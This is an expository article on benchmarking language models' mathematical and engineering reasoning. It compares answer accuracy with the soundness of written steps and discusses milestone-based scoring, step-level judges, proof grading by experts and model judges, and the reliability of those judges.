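| Logical gap | Whether the solution skips a step or makes a claim without support | o4-mini | 85.0% |
| Numerical approximation | Whether rounded decimals replace exact values in the argument | o1 | 26.9% |
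| Numerical computation | Whether the arithmetic is right, which it checks by writing and running Python code | GPT-4.1 mini | 6.8% |

xAI's Grok 3 mini had the most correct answers and the largest drop in score. Only 19.5% of its responses passed the logical-gap judge, so that check alone would have brought its score below 20%.

| Model | Correct answers (A) | Correct and sound (S) | Implied f |
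|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 92% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 76% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 37.5% | 3.0% | 92% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 43% |

In this table, o3 ranks last when only the answers are scored but first when the steps are included. Its low answer score is probably due to a 10,000-token limit, since its score for sound solutions rose to about 31% when Sheng and colleagues allowed more tokens. Raising o1's limit from 5,000 to 40,000 tokens made no difference.

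Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 7.0% of the problems correctly under the same limit, but all its responses passed the approximation judge. The unfinished responses probably contained nothing for that judge to flag, just as the bare answer "240" contained no steps for the grader of the shop problem to mark.

Blind guessing can't explain drops of this size. On the questions with six options, Grok 3 mini had 70.2% correct answers (A) and 7.7% sound solutions (s), so the guessing formula gives g = 0.68. The model would have had to guess right on about two thirds of the problems it couldn't prove, while always picking the most common option would be right on only 26%. On the questions that ask for a constant and offer no options, it had 72.9% correct answers and 4.2% sound solutions, which gives g = 0.72. Asking for a number instead of offering choices therefore does little to prevent correct answers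 without sound reasoning when a few trial values lead to the right number.

In one of the published solutions, OpenAI's o4-mini had to find the largest possible value of abc + bcd + cde + dea + eab, where a, b, c, d and e are positive numbers that add up to 5. It argued that the expression treats all five numbers alike, so the maximum must come when they are equal. That gives 5, which is correct, but the argument isn't valid in general. For example, the sum of the squares of two non-negative numbers also treats both numbers alike, but if they add up to 2, it is 2 when they are equal and 4 when they are 2 and 0.

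GPT-4o made a mistake more like the cancelling slips in the shop problem. It had to show that an expression is at least 13/3, or 78/18, but it computed the cube of one half as 1/6 instead of 1/8. Correct arithmetic from there would have given a lower bound of 77/18, just too small to prove the result. GPT-4o then made a second slip and wrote 79/18, so it chose the right option.

### Could the judges be wrong?

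Some of the drop could come from judges rejecting sound solutions. Sheng and colleagues checked the judges against human labels on 80 solutions, and each of the four step judges had a recall of 97% or 98%. Recall is the share of real positives that a judge labels as positive. If "positive" means a sound solution, each judge wrongly rejected only 2% or 3% of sound solutions.

The published figures support the reading that "positive" meant a solution passed. The computation judge's accuracy, precision and recall imply that it labelled about 86% of the trial solutions positive, and it passed 93% of the responses on the benchmark itself. If "positive" meant faulty, the same judge would have flagged about 86% of solutions in the trial but only 7% on the benchmark.

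If the judges make their mistakes independently, a sound solution has about a 91% chance of satisfying all four (0.97 × 0.98³). Grok 3 mini's 6.0% would then correspond to a true rate of at most 6.6%. The trial was small, and each recall figure is based on one wrongly rejected solution among about 40 sound ones, so the false-alarm rate could be as high as 13%. Four judges with that rate would pass 57% of sound solutions, and Grok 3 mini's true rate would still be only 10.5%. False alarms can therefore explain only a few points of the 65.5-point drop.

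The judges also miss faults, which makes models look better than they are. The computation judge passed about two thirds of the trial solutions that contained arithmetic errors. In one, a model added 0.4, 0.0294 and 1.6 and got 3.1294 instead of 2.0294. The judge checked a different calculation, found it correct and passed the solution.

The definition of a fault probably matters more than the judges' mistakes. The approximation judge rejects any solution that does arithmetic with rounded decimals, even if the rounding could not change the result. The logical-gap judge rejects unsupported claims, but a reasoning model may have worked out the support in its trace without including it in the reply. Since the prompt asked for rigorous steps, the omission is still a failure to do the task, but it doesn't show that the model guessed. The 6.0% is the share of problems on which Grok 3 mini wrote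 down an acceptable argument for a correct answer, and the model may have had such an argument for more of them.

### Answers and proofs for the same problems

In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) asked models for full solutions to 112 problems from four 2025 contests that normally check only the final answer. Former olympiad contestants and finalists in national selection then graded the solutions that had correct answers. If a model's answer was wrong, the researchers had it try again, so that the graders could judge the proof separately from the answer.

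Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar answer accuracy, but when Dekoninck and colleagues also required a correct proof, Gemini lost about 8% and o3 almost 30%. They write that only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof. This figure fits the reported loss much better as a share of all problems than as a share of correct answers, which would mean that o3 lost 40.5% of its accuracy. If so, o3 answered between 85% and 89% of the problems correctly, depending on whether the reported loss is a proportion or a number of percentage points, and f is roughly 30% to 33% for o3 and 8% or 9% for Gemini.

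One of the four contests was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A blind guess would almost never be right, so o3's faulty proofs must come mainly from shortcuts and gaps. As in ProcessBench, correct answers to harder problems more often had faulty proofs. Geometry had the highest rate of the four subjects. The graders agreed on about 90% of the proofs that two of them read, so some of Gemini's small loss may be grading error, but o3's loss is too large to explain that way.

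Models also seldom report that they could not solve a problem. Dekoninck and colleagues found such a statement in only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in the whole collection, and o3 wrote all but five of those 114. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a model to leave the answer blank when it has no proof.

In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested models' answers and proofs on separate sets of problems. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 olympiad problems with short answers, most of them altered so that models can't rely on memory. IMO-ProofBench has 30 basic and 30 advanced problems that require proofs, and human experts graded each proof from 0 to 7. The proof scores below are shares of the available points.

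| Model | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |

We can't calculate f by subtracting one column from another, because the problems differ in difficulty. Gemini Deep Think even scored higher on the basic proofs than on the short answers. Comparing two models within each column is safer. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1 scored almost the same on short answers, but o3 earned nearly twice as many points on the basic proofs and more than five times as many on the advanced ones.

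Gemini Deep Think's lead needs some caution. Luong and colleagues work at Google, and they used these benchmarks while developing the model.

### Proof scores in 2026

All these measurements used models from 2025 or earlier, and models have become much better at writing proofs since then. The clearest comparison comes from the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest of six proof problems. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested models on that year's problems because the usual benchmarks check only numerical answers, and it found serious flaws in the proofs. Luong and colleagues graded proofs for the same six problems later in 2025. GPT-5 earned 19.0% of the points, Gemini 2.5 Pro 33.3% and Claude Opus 4 11.9%.

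MathArena, a project that tests models on new mathematics contests, repeated the exercise with USAMO 2026. Intelligibberish's *GPT-5.4 Scores 95% on USAMO 2026* reports scores of 95.2% for GPT-5.4, 74.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 47.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Each contest has only six problems, so one problem can shift a score by up to 17 points. In 2025, for example, o3 scored 52.4%, far above the newer GPT-5. But all three companies' scores rose by at least 35 points, which is hard to attribute to an easier set of problems.

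A high proof score, S, limits f, the share of correct answers with faulty proofs. Since S = A(1 − f) and the share of correct answers, A, can't exceed 1, f can't exceed 1 − S. If we treat GPT-5.4's 95.2% as the share of problems it solved soundly, then at most about 5% of its correct answers to problems like these could have faulty proofs. That is well below o3's rate of about 30% in 2025, on contests easier than the USAMO. For Claude Opus 4.6, the same calculation gives a limit of 53%, so we can't tell from its proof score whether its correct answers are sound.

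Cheaper models have improved too. Cline, which makes a coding assistant, gave eight models the IMO 2026 problems and had their proofs graded blind. According to Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold medal cutoff. The strongest models had already achieved perfect scores on the contest.

Scores on IMO-ProofBench suggest a similar trend. In April 2026, Wizwand's *Proof writing on IMO-ProofBench* listed Gemini 3 Pro at 58.7% and DeepSeek-Math-V2 at 57.9%. QED-Nano, a model with only 4 billion parameters, scored 40.0%, or 56.9% with extra computation at test time. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 36.4% across the basic and advanced problems in 2025. The listing doesn't separate the two sets, but if Gemini 3 Pro's score covers both, it is about 22 points higher. QED-Nano's result also shows that small models can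 learn to write proofs, so the faults that Advani reported need not be typical of today's small models.

Research mathematics remains harder. First Proof is a contest in which AI systems try to prove research-level results. In its second round, in 2026, the best system solved six of the ten problems, according to Nature, while Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports six or seven. That system was built around ChatGPT and could call on a council of other models when it stopped making progress. Some systems cost almost $1,000 to run on a single problem and still got it wrong.

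The gap between answers and proofs has therefore narrowed sharply for the strongest models on contest mathematics, but it still varies widely between models. These contests give only an upper limit for f because, unlike Dekoninck and colleagues, they don't score answers and proofs separately on the same problems. They also ask for proofs, and a model may take less care on tasks that seem to check only the answer.

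The designer of a business-analysis benchmark can estimate f by having someone read a random sample of correct responses, but can't reuse a value from an olympiad. If 10 out of 100 sampled responses contain a faulty step, the 95% confidence interval for f runs from about 5% to 18%. If 80% of all answers are correct, the share of sound solutions is then between about 66% and 76%.

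## Scoring steps against known intermediate results

Reading a sample of correct responses by hand is slow, and someone has to do it again for every new model. If the designer already knows what each intermediate result should be, a program can do most of the scoring. This works best when a program also writes the problems.

For the shop problem, such a program (a template) would pick the number of items, the purchase price, the two selling prices and how many items sell at each. It would then write the question and calculate the takings from each batch, the total takings, the cost and the profit. New numbers give a new problem with known results, so a model can't rely on memorized figures, although it may still have memorized the method.

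The evaluator collects the model's written solution and searches it for each milestone. A number counts if it is close enough to the known value. Where the search fails, a model judge can read the response, in case the value appears in another form. The coverage of a response is then

coverage = milestones reached / all milestones

and a model's score is the average over its responses. In the shop problem, the response with cancelling slips reaches 4 of 6 milestones, a coverage of 0.67, and the one with a slip in the last step reaches all 6 despite its wrong answer.

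*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) applies this plan to an engineering benchmark. Its list excludes numbers given in the question, since a response can repeat them without doing any work, and includes the final answer. For the shop problem, this removes the quantities 30 and 10 and adds the profit of 240.

| Response | Final answer | Coverage of the original six | Coverage of 720, 120, 840, 600 and 240 |
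|---|---|---|---|
| Sound solution | Right | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Cancelling slips | Right | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Last slip | Wrong | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Bare answer | Right | 0 of 6 | 1 of 5 |

The second list is better for the last slip, which no longer gets full marks, but it gives the bare answer some credit for steps it doesn't include. Reporting the answer and the intermediate values separately avoids both problems.

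### Matching values and judging the rest

EngTrace counts a milestone as reached if the response states a number within 0.5% of it. For a milestone of 720, any number from 716.4 to 723.6 counts. A looser tolerance would accept more chance matches. To measure this effect, Gull and colleagues compared how well a response covered its own milestones with how well it covered those of other problems from the same template, which it should match only by chance. The difference was 0.705 at a tolerance of 0.5% and fell to 0.568 at 2%.

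The program also accepts values that differ by a unit conversion, such as a factor of 1,000 for metres and millimetres or 60 for minutes and seconds. This suits engineering but would cause errors in the shop example. Because 12 × 60 is 720, the program would credit a response that only repeated the $12 price with finding the takings from the first batch. EngTrace avoids this by dropping any milestone that matches a number in the question after such a conversion, but here that rule would remove both 720 and 600 (10 × 60). A business benchmark should leave out time conversions unless the problem needs them.

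The search ignores what a number refers to, where it appears and what it depends on. A response that gave 840 as the cost and 600 as the takings would still reach both milestones.

A model judge, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, checks the milestones that the search misses. It comes from a company whose models are not in the test. The judge is given the question, the response, and the name and correct value of each of these milestones, so it doesn't have to solve the problem. It labels each one "reached", "not needed" or "missing", and only "reached" earns credit. The judge handles 11% to 24% of the milestones, depending on the model under test.

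Gull and colleagues tested this rule by multiplying 88 milestone values by 1.37, which gave the judge numbers that no response had stated. The judge marked none of these as "reached" but marked 22 as "not needed." A benchmark that gave credit for "not needed" would therefore have credited a quarter of the false values.

### EngTrace's results

The current version of EngTrace has 150 templates, 30 for each of five branches of engineering. In 92 of them, the solution method varies from problem to problem, as well as the numbers. For example, in one template the solver has to calculate the peak flow of rainwater from a piece of land. If the land has two types of use, the solver first has to work out a weighted average of their runoff coefficients.

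An error in a template would affect every problem generated from it, so three experts in each branch solved one problem from every template by hand before they saw the reference solution. Gull and colleagues hid four faulty templates in each expert's set, and every expert rejected all four. In the first round, a majority of experts rejected 15 of the 147 templates that a panel of three language models had approved. The experts needed six rounds to approve all 150 templates unanimously.

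Eleven models then answered 15 problems from each template, for a total of 24,750 responses. The answer score in this table is close to the share of correct answers, but it gives half credit when only some parts of an answer are right.

| Model | Answer score | Templates with all 15 problems solved | Coverage | Correct answers with a flagged calculation | Calculations checked per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
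| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.988 | 90.0% | 0.899 | 0.6% | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.987 | 86.7% | 0.922 | 14.3% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.969 | 72.0% | 0.892 | 7.5% | 3.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.950 | 81.3% | 0.900 | 1.8% | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 0.899 | 51.3% | 0.892 | 23.2% | 10.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.808 | 31.3% | 0.812 | 14.7% | 3.8 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 are effectively tied on answers, and the difference in their coverage could be due to chance. But their arithmetic looks very different. The program redoes each calculation it can read and flags any result that doesn't follow from the numbers printed beside it. For example, it would flag 0.92979^(2/3) = 0.95300, because the correct value to five places is 0.95263. It flagged at least one calculation in 14.3% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct answers and in 0.6% of DeepSeek's.

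These percentages are the share of responses with at least one flag, not error rates, so a response with five flags counts the same as a response with one. A model that writes out more arithmetic also gives the program more to check. An expert confirmed 171 of 189 flags, so some flags are false alarms. The program also misses many real errors, so a response without a flag may still contain errors.

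Even so, the amount of arithmetic can't explain the whole difference. GLM-5.3 shows slightly more calculations per response than Claude Sonnet 5 but has flags in only 1.8% of its correct answers. Models also sometimes carry more decimal places than they print, but this accounts for only 12 of the 3,077 flags on correct answers. Claude Sonnet 5 probably prints more wrong figures than DeepSeek, but they rarely affect the result. The program reads only the written solution, so the figures in the reasoning trace may have been right.

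GLM-5.3's rank depends on how the benchmark treats empty responses. On 99 problems, it reached its limit of 32,768 tokens without giving an answer and scored zero. It ranks seventh of the eleven models when these zeros are included, but first when only responses that state an answer count. The empty responses were spread unevenly. GLM-5.3 scored 0.120 lower on advanced problems than on easy ones, and this gap vanished when Gull and colleagues left out the responses without an answer. Excluding them would therefore remove some of the hardest problems from the model's score, so a benchmark should report scores both with and without empty responses.

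Coverage also depends on what the prompt leads a model to write. In a separate experiment, Gull and colleagues added the governing equations to the question. All three models tested stated more milestones, raising coverage by 0.028 to 0.068, but only gpt-oss-20b clearly improved its answers. A higher coverage score may therefore mean only that a model has shown more of its work.

### How far to trust the checks

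To check the scoring, Gull and colleagues had experts label every step of 300 responses from five other models. The answer check agreed with the experts on 93.0% of responses. Milestone matching with the judge reached an F1 of 0.958. F1 combines the share of credited milestones that deserved credit with the share of deserving milestones that received it, and a perfect score is 1. These figures are probably a little high, because they used the same responses to choose most of the settings.

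Experts also checked a sample of the verdicts on the eleven models in the main test. They agreed with 160 of 166 verdicts that an answer was correct, which the program had made, and with 83 of 98 verdicts that a milestone had been reached, which the judge had made.

The checks are much weaker at finding faulty steps when the final answer is correct. A second check sends every step without an arithmetic flag to the judge, and in the validation study the two checks together found only 0.36 of these faulty steps. The current arithmetic check finds 0.43 on its own, so the combined figure may be somewhat out of date, but the two checks would probably still miss well over half of them.

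Errors of principle are even harder to catch. Gull and colleagues took 60 sound responses and changed a rule in each without changing any digits. One response correctly calculated the hydraulic radius of a channel, which is its area divided by its wetted perimeter, as R = A / P = 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864. The altered version changes the formula to R = P / A and keeps the numbers. The equivalent error in the shop example would be "profit = cost − takings = 840 − 600 = 240". The deterministic checks, which compare numbers by fixed rules, caught none of the 60 errors, and each of the four model judges caught about a third at most.

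Such errors were rare in the responses that the experts labelled. Of 178 faulty steps behind correct answers, 175 were slips in calculation. A benchmark that only tests whether a model can carry out a standard method loses little by missing the other three. Missing them matters more if the benchmark is meant to test whether the model understands why the method works, because a response with the wrong rule and the right numbers would get full marks.

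### Solutions that take another route

The main weakness of scoring against a reference is that a correct solution may never pass through the expected values. The shopkeeper could work out the profit on each batch directly:

30 × (24 − 15) = 270, 10 × (12 − 15) = −30, and 270 − 30 = 240.

This solution is arguably neater than the reference solution, but it contains none of 720, 120, 840 or 600. It reaches only 2 of the original 6 milestones, the given quantities 30 and 10. On the list that leaves out given numbers and includes the answer, it reaches 1 of 5, the same as the answer "240" with no working.

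Gull and colleagues report a real example in which the problem gives the velocity of a fluid at every point and asks for its vorticity, a measure of local rotation, at one of them. The reference solution evaluates two derivatives at that point, −1.3 and 2.6, and subtracts the first from the second to get 3.9. The model simplified the expression to 3x first, then substituted x = 1.3. Its solution was correct and shorter, but its coverage was one third because it contained only one of the three reference values, 3.9.

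One remedy is to remove the milestones ruled "not needed" from the total. This raises the scores and eliminates the difference between the two leading models.

| Scoring rule | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Number matching only | 0.903 | 0.861 |
| Matching, plus milestones the judge rules reached | 0.922 | 0.899 |
| The same, with "not needed" milestones removed | 0.984 | 0.982 |

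The difference under number matching alone is statistically significant, so a benchmark with no judge would have rated Claude Sonnet 5's derivations as better. The third row suggests that the model just follows the reference route more closely. But the adjusted scores are probably too high, since the judge excused a quarter of the false values in the earlier test. The standard scores are too low for models that take other routes, because in about a third of the "missing" rulings that experts read, the response had not needed the milestone. It makes sense to report both scores and to treat a difference between models as real only if it appears in both.

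Another remedy is to write several reference solutions and score the model's answer against the one it matches best. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) does this for 283 graduate-level science and engineering problems that combine text and images. Experts approved a second solution only if it took a substantially different path. Only 72 problems have a second solution and 14 have a third, so about three quarters have a single reference. Only one of the 30 mathematics problems has a second solution. Problems with a single reference may have other solutions, so a model that uses an unusual method can still lose marks.

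Step scores depend on the form of the reference solutions, which in the same benchmark include pictures as well as text. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 tied for the most correct text answers, at 38.3%, but got only about 38 out of 100 for their steps because they produced no images and scored zero on every visual step. GPT-5.4 paired with an image generator answered 33.2% correctly and got 71.5 for its steps. A score like this measures whether a model can draw its reasoning, which many users will not need.

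Differences only in the order or size of the steps are easier to handle. *Seeing is Not Reasoning* (2025), a benchmark on physical experiments, has a model list every logical order of the key steps. Each order must include all the key steps, so this doesn't help a solution that skips some. *DRT* (2026) tells its judge to count a reference step as matched even if the response merges it with another or splits it in two, and to count valid reasoning outside the reference separately. Under that rule, a response that writes 30 × 24 + 10 × 12 = 840 in one line need not lose marks for leaving out 720 and 120, but a response that works out the shopkeeper's profit per batch would still match very little of the reference.

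### Essential assertions and the HCRS rule

A shorter reference should allow more routes to the answer. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) wrote 150 mathematics problems and gave each a list of 2 to 10 assertions that they considered essential to any solution. For the shop, the list might include that the takings are 840, that the cost is 600 and that the profit is the difference. Even this list would not fit the shopkeeper's alternative, which never states the total takings. An assertion is essential only if every valid route needs it, and that is hard to establish.

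Their scoring rule is the Hazard-aware Chain-based Rule Score, or HCRS. A judge, Gemini 3 Pro, compares each step of the response with the essential assertions and marks it valid or invalid. If N is the number of steps in the response and L the number in the reference, the score out of 10 is

HCRS = 10 × (valid steps / N) − length penalty − early-error penalty

with a minimum of zero. The length penalty is 4re^r, where r = |N − L| / L, up to a maximum of 3 points. It is harsher on responses that are shorter than the reference. The early-error penalty depends on where the first invalid step comes. It is 5 points if the very first step is invalid, shrinks as the first error comes later, and disappears after step 25.

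Suppose the shop reference has three steps and the sound solution has five. Then r = 2/3, and the formula gives a length penalty of 5.2, which the cap reduces to 3. The solution therefore scores 7 out of 10 even though it is flawless. A response loses the full 3 points once it has about 47% more steps than the reference. This partly defeats the purpose of a minimal list, because a short reference causes ordinary solutions to be penalized for length.

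Zheng, Zhai and colleagues tested 14 models and found that 66 of 996 responses with correct answers, or 6.6%, scored 3 or less. They call these lucky guesses, which is too strong. Length alone can't bring a response below 7, so the judge must have rejected at least one step in each, but one may be enough. For example, if the reference has five steps and the judge rejects only the first step of an eight-step response, the response starts with 8.75 points, loses 3 for length and 5 for the early error, and ends with 0.75. If the rejected step was a valid start on another route, the response was not a lucky guess.

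Their comparison with human graders also raises doubts about relying on the reference steps. They measured agreement with a version of kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. HCRS, whose judge sees the reference steps, reached 0.436, while a judge that saw only the problem and the correct final answer reached 0.608. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues suggest that the second judge was better at accepting valid solutions that differ from the reference. This is plausible but surprising, since the human graders awarded up to 7 of their 10 points for covering the reference steps. The two scores also differ in their penalties, so the reference may not be the only cause of the gap.

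### Partial credit for wrong answers

Known intermediate results are more useful when the final answer is wrong, because they show how much of the solution the model got right. In EngTrace, responses with wrong final answers from the four lowest-scoring models still contain between 46% and 59% of the milestones. Matching the same responses against other problems from the same template suggests that they would contain at most 17.5% by chance. In most of these responses, the judge ruled at least one milestone missing, which points to where the solution went wrong.

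Claude Sonnet 5 gave only 20 wrong answers with milestones to check, and 11 of them reached every milestone. This can happen even though the final answer is usually a milestone, because the answer check is stricter. For example, some questions specify the number of decimal places, and a close value with the wrong rounding counts as wrong. Among the five strongest models, 38 of 126 incorrect verdicts were of this kind. Partial credit helps separate them from real failures of method.

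Experts who read 137 wrong answers from four models found mostly calculation slips, which made up 88% of their readings on easy problems and 57% on advanced ones. A wrong formula or principle accounted for 3% on easy problems and 28% on advanced ones. Scoring only the final answer gives all these answers zero, although a developer would have to fix the two kinds of error differently.

As a measure of partial credit, coverage can count one mistake against a response several times. Suppose a response to the shop problem makes a single mistake, 30 × 24 = 710, and then continues correctly to takings of 830 and a profit of 230. It misses 720 and 840, so it reaches 4 of 6 milestones, the same as the response with two cancelling slips. In a chain of ten results that each depend on the one before, a response could miss all ten milestones after an error in the first, but only one after an error in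 the last. School examiners often avoid this by giving credit for correct work on a wrong earlier figure. A template can do the same if it recalculates the later milestones from the model's number.

A simpler form of partial credit applies only to the final answer. *Classroom Final Exam* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects 449 university course problems, many of which ask for several quantities. It reports the average share of quantities a model gets right (66.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro) and the share of problems on which the model gets all of them right (59.7%). Partial credit raises the scores, but the ten models with results on the whole benchmark rank in the same order either way, apart from one tie. EngTrace's ranking also stayed the same when Gull and colleagues replaced half credit with credit in proportion to the parts answered correctly.

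### Single steps and whole solutions

Gao and colleagues also used the instructors' solutions to study why models fail. They split each solution into sub-questions with known answers, averaging about eleven per problem. They then took the problems that Gemini 3 Flash had failed to solve when given the whole problem and asked it one sub-question at a time, supplying the correct answers to the earlier ones. At most points in the solution, it answered about 80% to 90% of the sub-questions correctly.

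They conclude that the model can usually carry out a step when someone specifies it, but struggles to derive correct intermediate results and retain them over a long solution. Accumulated errors may explain part of this difficulty. If errors are independent, an accuracy of 80% to 90% per step leaves only 9% to 31% of eleven-step solutions free of mistakes, so the model could fail most of these problems without losing track of anything. The sub-questions also reveal part of the plan.

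In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues gave the model either the sub-questions alone or the sub-questions with their answers, then asked for the final answer. The sub-questions helped considerably more when they came with answers, especially answers from the middle of the solution. One sub-question with its answer helped almost as much as a long series of sub-questions without answers. This suggests that the model's main difficulty was getting the intermediate results right, and that listing what to calculate did not solve this. However, an intermediate answer also completes part of the calculation, so some of the gain was inevitable. The experiment covers only one model.

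On the same benchmark, a judge that compared Gemini 3 Flash's full responses with the instructor's full solutions wrongly accepted about 20 of the 305 text-only responses. When the judge first extracted the requested quantities and compared only those with the key, it wrongly accepted about one. A long reference solution can make a wrong response look right because the two have so much in common.

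Scoring against known intermediate results can also change which model scores highest. *Video-MME-Logical* (Kwan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses generated videos in which, for example, a ball lies under one of several cups and the cups change places. The program that makes the video records every swap. Some tasks require only the ball's final position, but eight of the 25 tasks require intermediate states, such as the full sequence of swaps.

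Gemini 3.1 Pro leads GPT-5.4 overall, 28.6% to 22.7%, although its scores at the three levels of difficulty average 25.9%. GPT-5.4 leads on the intermediate states, 17.4% to 10.8%. The overall results include the eight tasks on intermediate states, so they understate Gemini's lead on the other 17. On the easy counting tasks, the published figures imply that Gemini got 74% of the ordinary answers right and GPT-5.4 got 52%. When the models had to give the sequence of states, Gemini scored 35% and GPT-5.4 scored 63%.

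The reversal doesn't hold everywhere. On the cup and card tracking tasks, Gemini led on both kinds of question at the easy level, with 8.0% against 2.5% for the intermediate states. The scoring is also strict. A response has to give the whole sequence in a set structure and match the program's record exactly, so a response that misses one swap in eight scores the same as an empty one. Kwan and colleagues acknowledge that this may penalise a correct account that is worded differently. GPT-5.4's lead could therefore come partly from following the format better. Giving credit for each correct state, as EngTrace does for each milestone, would help show how much of the lead remains.

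## People, models and proof checkers as graders of written steps

The solution that works out the shop's profit batch by batch (270 − 30 = 240) is sound, although it matches almost nothing in the reference. To give it credit, a grader has to follow the argument and check whether each step holds. Proofs nearly always need this kind of grading, because a designer can't list in advance what every good proof will contain. The grader may be a human expert, a general-purpose model, a model trained to score steps, or a proof checker, a program that verifies proofs written in a formal language.

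### How often experts agree

Experts who read a proof the same way can still disagree about whether an omission matters, so they need guidelines. For the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues had 13 graders mark 5,062 proofs as correct or incorrect and give their reasons. Four experienced graders first tested the guidelines on about 300 proofs, and the team then clarified how many omissions and small mistakes a correct proof may contain. Graders could decline a proof that was too convoluted or outside their expertise. They flagged less than 3% of the proofs as uncertain.

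After several hundred proofs, the graders also received summaries in which o4-mini listed possible errors without giving a verdict. They reported that the summaries made them faster and better at finding mistakes. The summaries could have biased the graders towards the model's verdicts, but their agreement with o4-mini did not change significantly.

About 10% of the proofs went to two graders, who agreed on 90.4% of them. Suppose each grader is wrong with probability p and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

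0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives p ≈ 0.05, an error rate of about 5% for each grader. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the graders' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Most disagreements arose when one grader overlooked an error, and experts tend to miss the same errors. If both miss one, they agree, and the calculation treats their verdict as probably right.

At research level, graders also need to decide how finished a proof must be. In First Proof, the contest on research problems described earlier, a proof passes if it needs only "minor revisions", a standard familiar from academic journals. This presumably allows an unexplained routine step but not a gap that needs a new idea. Press reports left it unclear whether the best system in the second 2026 round solved six or seven of the ten problems. A single borderline proof could explain the uncertainty, and it would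 change the score by 10 percentage points.

### Model judges on the same proofs

A model judge receives the problem, the response and instructions to look for errors and give a verdict. Dekoninck and colleagues tested model judges on 292 proofs from their collection. GPT-5's verdict matched the human verdict on 89.3% of the proofs, and its majority verdict over five runs matched on 90.8%.

Both figures, 89.3% for GPT-5 and 90.4% for people, measure agreement with a human grader, who may be wrong. If the human verdicts are wrong 5% of the time and GPT-5's mistakes are independent of the graders', GPT-5's own error rate is about 6%. Because the sample is small, GPT-5's agreement rate could be 3 or 4 points higher or lower. GPT-5 was therefore about as reliable as one expert on this kind of proof.

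Other models were much less reliable. GPT-4.1 agreed with the human verdict on 61.4% of the proofs. Since only 36% of the proofs were correct, a judge that rejected every proof would have scored 64%. Models also tended to be worse at judging their own work. For example, o3 was right on 76.9% of its own proofs and on 85% to 88% of those by three other models. A benchmark should therefore not use a model to grade itself.

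### Lenient judges and harsh judges

A judge can accept a faulty proof or reject a sound one, and a single accuracy figure combines the two mistakes. *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) reports them separately for university-level proofs. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs for 272 problems, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading them. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. A pass required a score of at least 0.9 out of 1, which allows small gaps in the explanation.

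All seven model judges in the study passed more than that. The table shows three of them, and the figures marked "about" are calculated from the other published rates.

| Judge | Proofs passed | Faulty proofs accepted | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | About 2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | About 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |

Gonzalez and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is closest to the experts'. This is partly because its mistakes cancel out. Of every 100 proofs, it wrongly accepts about 13 and wrongly rejects about 8, so 21 verdicts are wrong but the pass rate is off by less than 5 points. GPT-5.2 Pro gets fewer verdicts wrong, about 18, but its pass rate is further from the experts'. A designer who compares only pass rates can easily choose the less accurate judge.

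Whether a model grades too high or too low also depends on the subject. In combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct an object that meets certain conditions, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 too high on average. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's scores were 0.14 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts in that field accept proofs that leave out standard steps, while some models penalise the omissions. If the models being graded are strong in different subjects, a judge whose bias varies by subject can change their ranking even when its overall bias is small.

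Newer judges have the same two weaknesses. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes 888 model-written proofs for undergraduate and doctoral exam problems. Experts checked each proof from beginning to end and separated easily repaired mistakes from those that invalidate the argument, because many proofs contain a harmless slip before a serious error. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, then compared each judge's explanation with the experts' notes.

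| Judge | Sound proofs accepted | Faulty proofs rejected | Faulty proofs rejected for good reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

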